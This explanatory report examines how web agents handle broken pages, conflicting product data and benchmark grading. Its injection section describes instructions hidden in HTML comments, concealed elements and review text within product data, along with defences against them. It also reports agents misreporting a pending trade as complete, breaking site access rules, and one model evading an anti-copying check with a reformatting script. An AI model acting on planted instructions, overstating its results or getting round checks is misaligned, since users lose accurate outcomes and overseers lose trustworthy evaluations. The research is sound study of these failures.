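No large study seems to have measured how often JSON-LD contradicts the visible page. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found conflicting information at three of the four companies they studied, but they made only one to four comparisons at each. One of the conflicts they describe was between two policy pages' statements about refunds and did not involve JSON-LD.

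*On using Product-Specific Schema.org from Web Data Commons* (2020) checked a large collection of product entries from the web against simple rules for the ten most common properties. Only 10.66% of the entries passed. Some had a product number or a whole description where the name should be. The rules tested whether a value was of the right kind, so whether an entry passed doesn't show whether its price was correct.

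Measuring how often a page's markup and visible text disagree should be feasible. *Verification and Validation of Semantic Annotations* (2019) proposed a tool that would compare each value in a page's markup with the page's content and score how well they agreed. Somebody could now run such a comparison on thousands of online shops, using a browser to render the pages.

They would have to check a sample by hand, because programs are bad at recognising contradictions. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues used fixed rules to assess the terms of 330 online shops, then had an AI model review 192 of the verdicts. The model agreed with only 28% of the reviewed verdicts that reported conflicting terms. The most common error was treating two clauses of one policy as two different policies.

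### `InStock` in the code, "Sold out" on the screen

Suppose an agent does see both versions of the jacket page at noon. An invented example shows how much it should trust each one. Of 1,000 sizes in various shops, 800 are in stock and 200 are sold out. The JSON-LD is correct for every size in stock but still lists 20 of the sold-out sizes as `InStock`. The visible status is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the JSON-LD, perhaps because the script marks a size as sold out when its request for the stock figure fails.

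| What the agent finds | Actually in stock | Actually sold out | Chance of being in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| `InStock`, visible page also shows it as available | 792 | 0.2 | over 99.9% |
| `InStock`, page is blank | 800 | 20 | 98% |
| `InStock`, visible page shows "Sold out" | 8 | 19.8 | 29% |

If the agent trusted the JSON-LD on a blank page, it would be right 98% of the time, but it would get no warning about the 20 sizes that had sold out. The risk is greater for popular products. If half of the 1,000 sizes were sold out and the JSON-LD missed a tenth of those, only 91% of the sizes listed as `InStock` would be available.

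When a page's code and visible text conflict, the agent should first check that they describe the same colour and size. It should then reload the page and let the scripts finish, which would correct many temporary errors. If the button still shows "Sold out", the agent should generally rely on the button, because the script requested that status more recently and the shop shows it to customers.

Trying to add the jacket to the basket would be a stronger test, but de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that apparently harmless actions like this can reserve scarce stock. The agent should ask the user first. Checking the shop's category page is safer but less informative, because that page may use the same stored data as the JSON-LD.

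Some of this checking can be automated. Zhang and colleagues tested a harness that crops the screenshot to the chosen element and prompts the model to check whether it shows the target. If it doesn't, the harness looks for another element that does. When labels were altered, this reduced the four models' rate of wrong clicks from almost 100% to between 56% and 75%.

A correct value can also be incomplete. The jacket's JSON-LD gives a price of £89.00 but doesn't mention delivery, so a user with a budget of £90 can't tell whether the total is within it. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues could work out the total cost from the offer and policy pages of only 18 of the 330 shops. Another 178 didn't give enough information to calculate the total, 137 of them because they left out the amount or rate of tax. The rules couldn't classify the rest.

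If the page stays blank, the agent cannot make most of these checks. It can still use the JSON-LD, but it should tell the user that it could not confirm the stock status in the page's visible text.

### Instructions that visitors can't see

Page source can also contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in the hope that the agent will follow them instead of the user's request. They might be in an HTML comment, which browsers never display, or in an element that the page hides. They could also be in the JSON-LD, since a product's data block can include customer reviews, which anyone may be able to write.

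Visitors might report such a message if they saw it in the middle of a shop page, but hidden text can go unnoticed, and an agent that opens the source may read it along with the product data. GPT-5.4 searches the source for exact strings, which reduces its exposure somewhat because it sees only the text around its matches.

Site owners often don't write everything on their pages. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, cites a count in which 92% of web pages had content from third parties, such as advertisers. Advertisers also have a milder reason to write for agents, which is to get clicks. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested agents on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's home page and found that off-screen text could get them to click ads they had otherwise ignored.

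Iqbal added attacks to copies of 1,091 real web pages, assuming the attacker controlled only third-party content. Against a conventional agent, which reads the whole page at once, 73.1% of the attacks succeeded. Iqbal's defence, INTACT, tracks which party created or changed each element. It shows the model one element at a time, so an advertisement's text can't influence what the agent does with the checkout button. It also blocks any action the element doesn't support, such as clicking a plain heading, and asks the user before the agent acts on third-party content.

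With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks got through, and none of them could do more than make the agent ask the user for permission. The defence disrupted 3.7% of ordinary tasks. It also made the agent slower, although Iqbal expects that handling elements in parallel would remove most of the delay.

INTACT would probably protect an agent less when it reads page source. A view-source tab shows the whole file as one text, without the separate elements that the defence relies on. INTACT also treats everything the site's own server sends as trusted, so a malicious review in a shop's JSON-LD would count as the shop's own text.

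Adding a screenshot doesn't necessarily protect the agent either. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), 9 of 104 attacks on a test calendar site succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when it read only the accessibility tree, and 11 of 105 succeeded when it also received screenshots. The difference could easily be due to chance. These rates are much lower than Iqbal's 73.1%, but the two studies used different attacks and measures of success, so the rates don't show which agent is safer.

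*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) recommends several layers of protection, including cleaning the input and separating the part of the agent that plans from the part that acts. For product data, cleaning can be strict, because Schema.org has a short list of permitted values for availability and a price is a number. A harness could extract just these fields from the JSON-LD, reject anything else and pass the result to the model. An attacker would then have nowhere to write an instruction, although the shop's data could still be wrong.

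### What the user can check afterwards

People find it difficult to check an agent's work even when every fact comes from a visible page. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs from two web benchmarks and marked every step a person would need to see to verify the answer, including search queries and filters as well as the facts themselves. On average, 3.09 of the 12.26 steps in a run, about a quarter, served as evidence, and 2.20 of the 5.18 pages visited contained such a step. The other steps were mostly failed attempts, scrolling and fruitless searches.

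The usual aids all have weaknesses. A full log contains everything, but users have to find the important quarter of it themselves. A summary is short, but the model may misreport what it did. A link takes the user to the right address, but often without the filters or sorting the agent applied.

HANSEL, the tool these researchers built, uses a language model to pick out the evidence pages, then restores them as the agent saw them and highlights the relevant text. In a study with 14 participants, people who checked answers correctly did so faster and with less effort when they used HANSEL. The tool found 86.3% of the pages the researchers had marked as evidence.

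Highlighting works badly for a fact from JSON-LD, because the page has no visible passage to highlight. If the user follows a link to the jacket page, they see a size button but not the line that the agent read. If the button now shows "Sold out", the user can't tell whether the agent made a mistake, the JSON-LD was out of date, or somebody has since bought the last jacket.

Researchers who use embedded data have the same difficulty. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks what AI companies charge, recovered 13,829 prices from data blocks in archived web pages. None of these prices appeared in the visible text. Its authors checked 40 prices by hand against their sources and found all 40 correct. But this sample came from current pages, so it didn't test the prices from the archive. They also published a random sample of 1,051 entries from the whole collection for others to inspect.

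An agent can make its answer easier to check by saving the line it found, with the page's address and the time. The time matters for stock, as it did for the archived yoga schedules. This record could help the user understand a mistake but wouldn't settle a dispute with the shop. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues put an agent's own record in the weakest class of evidence, because it proves only what the agent reports having seen. A copy saved by an independent service would be better proof of what the shop published.

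For most purchases, the user can open the page themselves, and it will often work in their browser even if it failed in the agent's. The agent only has to tell them why they should look, and could write, "The shop's product data listed medium as in stock at 12:04. The page itself didn't load for me, so please check the size before you order."

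## How often agents recover when pages are broken on purpose

Most of the workarounds described so far are known because somebody noticed them in the records of an agent's work, so they are poor evidence of how often agents cope with broken pages. To measure this, researchers can break pages on purpose and compare agents' results on the same tasks with broken and working pages.

BreakingWeb, a benchmark from Duke University and Amazon, has 519 tasks in which web pages are broken on purpose. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that small faults cut the number of tasks six agents completed by about two fifths. For people who did a sample of the same tasks, the reduction was about an eighth.

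### The same task with and without a fault

The researchers built imitations of Gmail, Amazon, Reddit, Booking.com and the share-trading site Robinhood, plus a student course site and a patient portal. Each agent does every task twice with the same instruction and starting data, once with the site working normally and once with a fault.

After each run, a program checks the data stored on the site's server. For example, if the user wanted five unread invoice emails marked as read, the agent must have marked all five and left every other email alone. The agent gets no credit if the server never made the change, even if the page showed a "Saved" message.

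The faults occur at four layers. Some of the examples in the table come from *PrimBench*, an earlier description of the same benchmark.

| Layer | Example of a fault | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Site content | Three near-copies of the cheapest charging cable, all at the same price | Read the full listings |
| Stored records | A contact list in random order | Go by the names, not the positions |
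| Network | An error 503 the first two times the agent stars an email | Try again |
| Page in the browser | An almost invisible layer that catches clicks | Press Escape |

About 60% of the tasks have faults at one layer, and the rest combine two or three. Most faults are in the content or the network, and only about 40 are in the browser.

Yin and colleagues require every fault to be noticeable and to leave a way to finish the task with a few extra actions. The cable example arguably breaks the second requirement. The user asks for the cheapest item in Electronics, and four cables now cost $7.99, but the test accepts only the original one. An agent that chose the two-pack at that price would fail, although many users would be happy with that choice.

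### Agents and people

The six main agents read each page as text. They could take up to 40 actions per run, and this limit ended fewer than 1% of runs.

| Tasks completed (%) | Normal site | With a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 44.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1 | 15.2 |
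| Average of the six agents | 55.8 | 32.9 |
| People, first attempt | 76.4 | 66.4 |
| People, second attempt | 80.7 | 75.0 |

The faults lowered the agents' average by 22.9 percentage points, compared with 10.0 for people on their first attempt. People's median time rose only slightly, from 76 seconds to 82. When people repeated the task immediately afterwards, the faults lowered their average by 5.7 points.

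The human figures are rough. They come from 140 of the tasks and four main participants, all research collaborators, whose first-attempt success on the normal sites ranged from 60% to 89%. When other people repeated a sample of 35 recorded attempts, they got the same outcome only 69% of the time. But the gap between agents and people is too large for these problems to explain easily. All six models have newer successors, which may recover more often.

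Yin and colleagues also report that, on average, an agent failed 49% of the tasks that it had solved on the normal site. Some of those failures are due to chance, because each agent tried each version only once, and agents don't always succeed twice at the same task. Agents must also have solved some tasks only when there was a fault, since the total number of successes fell by 41% rather than 49%. The average drop is fairly stable. When Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each did 140 of the tasks three times, they lost about 27 points, with little variation between rounds.

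### Runs that ended before the task was done

The agents rarely failed by getting stuck. In 75% of the failures that the researchers classified (1,380 of 1,841), the agent ended the run with a required change missing. In another 18%, it made the required changes but also altered something it should have left alone. The remaining 7% were cases such as repeating one action without progress. About 250 other failures fitted none of these categories. Including them lowers the share of failures in which the agent ended the run too early to 66%.

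Agents were especially likely to fail when the server discarded a request but replied that it had succeeded. They failed 70% of the 504 runs with this fault. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on the imitation Amazon site, got a success response and finished at step 5 without opening the order page to check that the return was there. Yin and colleagues had told the agents to verify that the task was complete before finishing.

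In another run, Gemini found a workaround that only half succeeded. The user wanted to sell their worst-performing shares and buy more of the best-performing ones. When the first order returned a 503 error, Gemini switched to the advanced trading form and tried a different type of order. The site then showed the order as pending, but Gemini told the user it had placed both orders successfully. The run passed none of the eight checks.

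Checking afterwards would not have prevented all 1,380 failures. An agent that buys the wrong cable also ends its run with a required change missing, but checking the basket would confirm only that it had added a cable. More than a third of these failures came from tasks where the main difficulty was choosing the right item or control.

When the site had a fault, agents were wrong in most of the runs they ended as finished, from 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 85% for GPT-5.4-mini. This error rate is the more useful number for users, because it means an agent's report that it has returned a parcel is weak evidence if the site has been misbehaving.

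### Text and screenshots

Yin and colleagues also tested three of the models with screenshots alone. These agents had to click at coordinates, while the text agents worked from an outline based on the accessibility tree.

| Tasks completed (%) | Text, normal | Text, fault | Screenshots, normal | Screenshots, fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 44.5 | 28.1 | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 15.8 |
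| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 35.1 | 10.2 | 5.6 |

The screenshot agents lost fewer points because their scores were lower to begin with. Gemini lost 53% of its normal successes with screenshots and 38% with text. Opus lost 53% and 42%, and GPT-5.4 lost a little under half either way.

The screenshot agents also failed differently. Of their classified failures, 57% were action failures, mostly repeats of the same action, and 42% were runs that ended too early. GPT-5.4 was the exception, since two thirds of its failures were still runs that ended too early.

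The two groups used different harnesses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using screenshots. GPT-5.4 completed only 10% of the normal tasks from screenshots, although it had fully completed a third of the much longer Odysseys tasks that way. Its harness in this test allowed only one action per step and probably suited it badly in other ways too.

### Faults that require another way to act

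*PrimBench* classifies each fault by the ability an agent mainly needs to recover from it. The category closest to reading page source is "exploration", which means finding another way to act when the obvious one is blocked. For example, the site may lack a label or watchlist that the task assumes, so the agent has to create it. The item the user wants may be in an unusual folder, or a product's title may stop responding to clicks while its picture still works.

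These faults lowered the mean score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pass rate by 7 points. These average drops are small, but the agents completed only 38% of the tasks on the normal sites, and a fault can't lower the result of a task that the agent was going to fail anyway. People also found the tasks hard, completing five of ten on the normal sites and four of ten with a fault.

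When the site had a fault, agents failed an average of 34% of the exploration tasks they had solved on the normal site. This ranged from 18% for the least affected agent to 62% for the most affected. The effect is much larger than the average drop suggests.

Some of these losses are chance, though. The published percentages correspond to 37 tasks, on which the six agents succeeded 84 times in total on the normal sites and 68 times with faults. If they lost about a third of the 84 successes, or 28, they must have gained about 12 on tasks they had failed before. The faults can hardly have helped, so those gains were probably luck, and a similar number of the losses may have been bad luck.

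The exploration tasks also contain few blocked controls, since only five faults in the whole benchmark hide or disable one. About half of the faults in exploration tasks are in the site's content, such as filler text around the information the agent needs. The fault most like the blank page at the shoe shop is a loading placeholder that stays until the agent refreshes or leaves the page. It occurs once in the benchmark, under a different label.

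Reading page source would seldom have helped, because the sites send a mostly empty page and load their data separately. The agents also had few ways to open the source. Yin and colleagues list actions such as clicking, typing into fields and scrolling, but not entering an address or running a script. The list may be incomplete, because they elsewhere mention a finishing command that isn't on it. They don't report any run in which an agent recovered by reading the source or calling the page's scripts.

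### Giving up in 2025

An older test found agents failing in nearly the opposite way. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a program between the agent and the website to delay responses or replace them with errors. This added faults to three existing benchmarks without changing the sites or the agents, which used GPT-4o. In some runs, the agents also received a short instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

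| Tasks completed (%) | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4 | 17.0 | 42.0 |
| Network error | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1 | 3.6 | 41.0 |
| Server error | 5.3 | 7.1 | 30.0 |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0 | 8.9 | 41.0 |

On WebArena, the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to about three when there was an error. The agents often reported that the task was impossible when they only needed to reload the page. The instruction helped in five of the six comparisons, but how much it helped on WebVoyager is unclear because Kara and colleagues give a gain of 0.25 points for server errors in their text and 11 in their table.

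The agents in BreakingWeb usually carried on and then reported success too early. Better models are probably part of the reason, but the faults differ too. An agent can easily tell from an error page that something is wrong, but it has a reason to stop when it sees a false success message.

*WAREX* also delayed the pages' scripts, which is closer to what happened at the shoe shop. The delay made little difference on WebVoyager's live sites. On REAL, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times, and a smaller model that couldn't see screenshots did so 15 times. *WAREX* notes that the smaller model had trouble detecting the fault.

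### Undoing a mistake

An agent may also need to recover from its own error, such as opening the wrong menu or overwriting text. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents return to the point before the mistake. Most of its tasks used desktop programs, and only 13% of the tasks in one benchmark and 21% in the other were on the web.

The researchers kept only successful runs that succeeded again in three replays. They replayed each run partway, then had the same model deliberately take a wrong step. The agent then continued without being told to go back. It counted as recovered if the screen looked almost exactly as it had before the mistake and replaying the rest of the original actions completed the task.

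With at most two steps to recover, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned to the earlier state 27% of the time and GPT-5.4 18%. With ten steps, the rates were 6% and 5%. The rates probably fell because the agents used the extra steps to continue with the task, not because they got worse at undoing mistakes. If an agent corrects an overwritten sentence and then finishes the document, the test counts it as a failure because the agent has not returned to the earlier state.

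The low rates therefore show that agents seldom go back, not that they are unable to finish. When Bang and colleagues gave the agents a picture of the earlier state and told them to restore it, success rose by about 18 points on average, so agents evidently have some ability to go back that they don't use unprompted.

Adding this kind of recovery to full tasks had little effect. Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer use, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With two runs of each version, differences this small could be chance. But a failed attempt to go back can make things worse. In one case, an agent scrolled as if it had reopened a font menu, but a terminal window was covering the screen.

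### Finding a fact and changing a site

BreakingWeb's poor results don't contradict the 23 runs in which GPT-5.4 read page source, because the tasks are different. At the shoe shop, the agent only needed a fact, which it could find in the source. A return or a share order doesn't exist until the server accepts it, and reading the source can't make that happen. An agent that can run scripts could send the request itself, but that is riskier, and a false success reply could still mislead it.

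Even on working sites, agents seem to do better at reading than at writing or submitting. Skyvern's *Web Bench* tests agents with 5,750 tasks on 452 live websites. Collab365's *New benchmark shows web agents still fail at half of common work* reports that agents scored above 70% on its read-only tasks but 46.6% on tasks that involved writing or submitting something. These results are from an earlier generation of models, and the two kinds of task may differ in other ways, such as length.

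The best test of reading tasks with an obstacle is *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The user asks for a fact and links to a page, but the agent can't open it because of a login, a paywall, a lasting server error or a similar block. In some versions, a legitimate copy exists elsewhere, perhaps in a web archive. In others there is none, and the agent should say so.

Thirteen models succeeded on 89.4% of tasks without a block and 43.7% with one. When there was a legitimate alternative, they found and used it in 35.2% of cases on invented websites and 70.1% on recordings of real ones. The invented sites were deliberately made harder, since their search engine favoured similar-looking pages with wrong answers. On the recordings, the newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-6.1-Sol, recovered in 95.5% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 47.7%.

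So a strong model can often find a fact by another route, which fits what GPT-5.4 did at the shoe shop. But that route may break a site's access rules. On the recordings of real sites, the models broke these rules in 17.7% of runs, for example by posing as a different visitor or ignoring robots.txt. Liu and colleagues had not told them the rules. When they gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the rules and a checklist to go through before answering on the invented sites, its success rate rose from 57.8% to 70.7%, and its violations fell from 11.0% to 8.3%.

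Selection also helps explain why individual runs look so much better than the averages. An agent that recovers from 30 of every 100 broken pages still produces 30 impressive runs, but a paired trial also counts the 70 runs in which it didn't recover.

Nobody seems to have tested source-reading by giving an agent the same saved product pages twice, once working and once with the script disabled. Such a test would show how often the agent opens the source of a blank page and how often it then gives the right answer.

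## What a benchmark measures when the agent does not use the interface

Benchmarks for web agents usually set tasks on ordinary websites and count how many the agent completes. People read the score as a measure of how well the agent uses websites, including whether it can find the right button, click it and understand what appears next. That reading assumes the agent completed the tasks through the interface, but many benchmarks don't check this.

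The assumption that a correct answer was found through the interface is fairly safe for people, since few would open a page's source to find a shoe size. But an agent may read the source as well as the page, so if a price appears in both, a correct answer alone doesn't show which one the agent used.

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes computer use at four levels: the input, its effect in the interface, the method and the goal. For example, clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S are different inputs with the same effect. Benchmarks mostly check whether the agent reached the goal, but a claim that the agent can use websites is about the other three levels.

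A workaround can also make an agent look worse than it is. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on the clinical-trials task in Odysseys after it switched from a working website to a script, so the score is weak evidence of how well it could have used the site.

### Web tasks that a search engine can answer

The problem is older than GPT-5.4. *WebVoyager* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 websites, together with an agent that worked mainly from screenshots. A text-only version of the agent did slightly better on the recipe site Allrecipes and about as well on four other sites, so an agent could score well on some sites without seeing the page.

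By early 2025, some developers were reporting scores of nearly 90% on this benchmark. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a very simple agent would do. The agent wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks.

Xue and colleagues then assembled a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. They started each agent on the relevant site and told it not to use Google Search. In the table, the WebVoyager scores for Browser Use and Operator are the ones their developers reported.

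| Tasks completed (%) | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search agent | 51 | 22 |
| Browser Use | 89 | 30 |
| OpenAI Operator | 87 | 61 |

Easy tasks can inflate a benchmark score. OpenAI reported that Operator solved 87% of WebVoyager tasks, and the search agent could solve 51%. If Operator solved every task that the search agent could, then out of every 100 tasks it solved 36 of the other 49, or roughly 73% of those that needed more than a search.

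Browser Use's much larger drop must have other causes too. Its developers had removed 55 WebVoyager tasks as impossible, and they rechecked by hand only the runs their automatic judge hadn't passed. WebVoyager's own judge also reads the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues found that it often passed runs whose answers contained invented details, so they had their own judge look only at the actions and screenshots.

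These results are dated, since the agents are from 2025 or earlier. A later version of the benchmark deals with the shortcuts more directly. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, checked all 643 original tasks and found that about 15% hardly needed a web agent. One was to find the men's 100-metre world record, which a language model probably knows from training. They replaced such tasks and named the website to use in most of the others, so "find a recipe for a vegetarian lasagna" became a request to find one on Allrecipes. When a task names a website, an agent that gets the answer from another site fails.

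Operator completed 68.6% of the revised tasks. The site rule can't explain the whole difference from 87%, because Akkil and colleagues also changed the tasks and had two people review every run. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which builds a competing web agent, so they have some interest in showing that rivals' scores are too high.

A rule requiring agents to stay on the site wouldn't rule out every workaround. Opus 4.6 would have broken it by using copies of the yoga schedules from the Internet Archive, but GPT-5.4 would not have, because it read the source of the shoe shop's own page.

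### Desktop tasks that a script can do

In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI found a similar problem in OSWorld, a popular test of desktop computer use. OSWorld gives an agent a simulated Ubuntu computer and tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or a photograph. After the run, a program checks the computer's state, and any sequence of actions that produces the right state passes.

One of Epoch's two authors went through all 361 tasks and the other reviewed a random sample. They estimated that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, and could replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. In one task from the second group, the user wants every blank cell in a table filled with the value above it. An agent has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a few lines of Python can do the rest.

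These figures show what agents could do. Epoch didn't count how often they did it, but it did find examples. When a task asked Claude Sonnet 4 to collect contact details in a spreadsheet, it installed two Python packages for handling tables, although its harness had no separate tool for running code.

By 2026, coding agents could complete far more OSWorld tasks from the command line. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reports scores for two of them, Codex and Claude Code, on an updated version of the test, alongside scores for the same models working from screenshots.

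| Tasks completed (%) | Screenshots | Command line | Command line, after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0 | 49.9 | 68.5 |

The audited scores are close to the 72% that people achieved in the original OSWorld study. The screenshot scores have no audited version and might also rise after an audit, so the two sets are only roughly comparable. Still, an agent can score about 70% on OSWorld with little skill at using a mouse.

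OSWorld 2.0 still has the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 12 points lower on it when Lu and colleagues told the model not to change files with commands. Both scores are valid, but only the lower one comes close to measuring how well the model edits documents through the interface.

### Rebuilding a website without copying it

Some tests let an agent read a page's source but restrict how it may use that source. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, an agent must build its own version of a working program or website that it is given. The benchmark has 250 of these tasks, 50 each for Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web.

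Hidden tests then evaluate the finished copy. Some use a program to operate it and check its text and behaviour. In others, a vision model checks whether a screenshot of the copy matches a written description of the original.

For desktop programs, the benchmark hides the original code, so the agent has to learn how the program works by using it. The benchmark can't hide a website's HTML, because the browser needs it to display the page. The agent is therefore allowed to read the HTML, styles and scripts, but it is instructed not to copy raw HTML into its own site or to store the page's structure and replay it. If the checks detect such copying, the task's score is capped at 10%.

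Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash got around these checks when rebuilding a site called Kartova. It saved the raw HTML of 370 pages in one file, then reread the instructions, which banned copying HTML, and deleted the file. Next it wrote a script that extracted the headings, paragraphs, images and categories from the same 370 pages and saved them in a different format. The new file held 5.23 MiB of material from the original site, but the checks missed it because they looked mainly for copied code.

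The Kartova copy scored 54.8% on the programmed tests and 14.6% on the visual ones, an average of 34.7%. If the checks had caught the copying, it would have kept at most 10%.

The same model was caught copying on another site, Ablira, where it saved material from 62 pages into a 49.8 MiB folder and wrote only 57.8 KiB of code itself. Without the penalty, that copy's two scores would have averaged 56.8%.

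*RecreationWorld* classifies both runs as integrity failures. The Kartova case is harder to judge, because any faithful copy of a website has to contain the site's words, even if the agent types them out by hand. But Gemini extracted the text of every page with a script, which let it skip much of the work of exploring the site and deciding what to build. It isn't clear whether Gemini meant to evade the rule or thought that removing the HTML was enough to comply.

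The scores on the programmed and visual tests are more informative separately than as an average. Copied text helps an agent pass tests that look for text, but it doesn't reproduce the layout. In a run with no reported copying, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max rebuilt the website of the programming tool webpack and scored 87.2% on the programmed tests and 83.6% on the visual tests. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but a large gap between the two scores would be a good reason to inspect the code.

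Tests that click something and check what changes are also harder to pass with copied text. In the web tasks, the four models Alibaba analysed in detail, including Qwen3.8-Max, scored 28 to 37 points lower on tests of interaction than on tests of fixed content.

### How Odysseys grades a run

Odysseys requires evidence that a judge can see, but it doesn't prescribe a route. Each task has 3 to 12 criteria, each stating a requirement and how to verify it. For example, the agent may have to open a cookware shop's product page and show whether a pot comes in light green.

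Jang and colleagues rewrote the task prompts to make this kind of checking possible. In the rewritten prompts, the user typically asks the agent to leave pages open in tabs, put items in a cart or set up a side-by-side comparison. These requests are plausible, and carrying them out leaves traces in the screenshots.

The judge is a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each criterion, it receives the user's request, the agent's complete list of actions and every screenshot in order, and must give a pass or fail based on what they show. If the task requires a filter, for example, they must show that the filter changed the results.

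Jang and colleagues tested this method by comparing human verdicts on 120 of Opus 4.6's runs with those of the Odysseys judge and of the Online-Mind2Web judge, which gives a single verdict on the whole run.

| Automatic verdict | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| On each criterion | 92.3% | 0.79 |
| On the whole task, from its criteria | 92.6% | 0.85 |
| On the whole run at once | 75.2% | 0.51 |

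Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If most criteria pass, two graders who pass nearly everything will often agree even if neither looks closely. For the individual criteria, the published figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement about 64% of the time:

```text
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
      = (0.923 − 0.637) / (1 − 0.637)
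      = 0.79
```

A kappa of 0.79 means the judge's agreement with the people was about four fifths of the way from chance to perfect. The judge scored whole tasks slightly too high, since the people found at least one failed criterion in about 10% of the runs it scored as perfect.

The agreement is good, but it doesn't show that the agents' facts were correct. The people and the judge examined the same runs, so an out-of-date stock status could have misled both. All 120 runs came from Opus, so the comparison also didn't test how the judge handles GPT-5.4's frequent use of page source.

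### Four ways to score the shoe-shop run

GPT-5.4's shoe-shop run got full marks in Odysseys, although the product page never appeared on screen. Other reasonable scoring rules would have given different results.

| Rule | What the agent must do | Shoe-shop run | What the rule measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Report the correct shoe, size and price | Probably passes | Whether the user gets true information |
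| Final state | Leave both product pages open | Passes if only the addresses count | Whether the agent leaves the computer as the user asked |
| Visible evidence | Show support for the answer in the screenshots | Passes if source code counts | Whether a grader can check the answer from the record |
| Prescribed route | Find the facts on the displayed page | Fails | Whether the agent can read and operate the page |

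The right-answer rule is closest to what the user cares about. Its result is only "probably" because Jang and colleagues don't report comparing the answer with a working copy of the page. Under this rule, an agent that guessed correctly also scores the same as one that found the shoe.

OSWorld and BreakingWeb both use a final-state rule, which BreakingWeb applies by checking the data on the site's server. This rule works well when the user wants something changed, such as a spreadsheet or an order. It works less well for the shoes because the user wanted to compare two pages by eye. A program that read the tabs' addresses would find both pages open even though one of them looked blank to the user.

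Odysseys mainly uses visible evidence. GPT-5.4 opened the source in an ordinary browser tab, so the shop's data appeared in the screenshots. The judge could see it, but the user would have struggled to check it, since most shoppers can't read JSON-LD. A stricter version of the rule could require evidence that the user would understand.

Under the prescribed-route rule, the agent fails even if everything it told the user is true. It could have passed by reloading the page successfully or choosing another shop, since the user allowed any shoe site. Emergence WebVoyager permits a new attempt when a temporary outage or another outside problem clearly caused the failure. A similar allowance would be fair here if the shop's site was at fault, but not if the agent broke the page.

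Even this failure would be weak evidence about GPT-5.4's vision, because to read the source it had to use the address bar, search with a keyboard shortcut and read small text in a screenshot. It used Chrome's interface competently and avoided only the shop's interface. A command-line agent that downloads the same HTML doesn't need vision.

The strictest rule would lower GPT-5.4's overall score by at most 11.5 percentage points. The model fully completed 67 of the 200 tasks, or 33.5%. If all 23 source-reading runs were among those 67 and were counted as failures, the score would fall to 22.0%. The real effect is almost certainly smaller, because some of the 23 runs had probably failed anyway. Most of GPT-5.4's successes therefore can't be due to reading page source, though some may involve other workarounds that nobody counted.

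### What the tests should reward

Someone who wants shoes for an evening event has reason to care whether the agent read the size from a button or a data block only if the method makes the answer less reliable, breaks a rule or leaves them unable to check the result. A test that failed every agent for reading the source would penalise a useful way of dealing with broken pages.

Working through code can also save the user time and money. RecreationWorld compared two ways for Claude Opus 4.8 to operate Windows programs. In one, it requested each click or keystroke separately. In the other, it could write short scripts that combined many of them. With scripts, the estimated model cost per task fell from $90.50 to $41.58 and the time from 4.1 to 3.0 hours, while the quality of the results was similar. Each task had only one run with each method.

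Some users, however, do want to control how an agent finds an answer. Akkil and colleagues point out that companies often restrict agents to approved websites and tools. For such a company, an agent that gets the right answer from an unapproved site has failed.

Many tasks, such as editing a drawing on a canvas or checking whether a dress and a pair of shoes match, have no text version that an agent could read instead. If an agent does well on a benchmark by reading code, its developers may not discover how badly it sees until a customer gives it one of these tasks.

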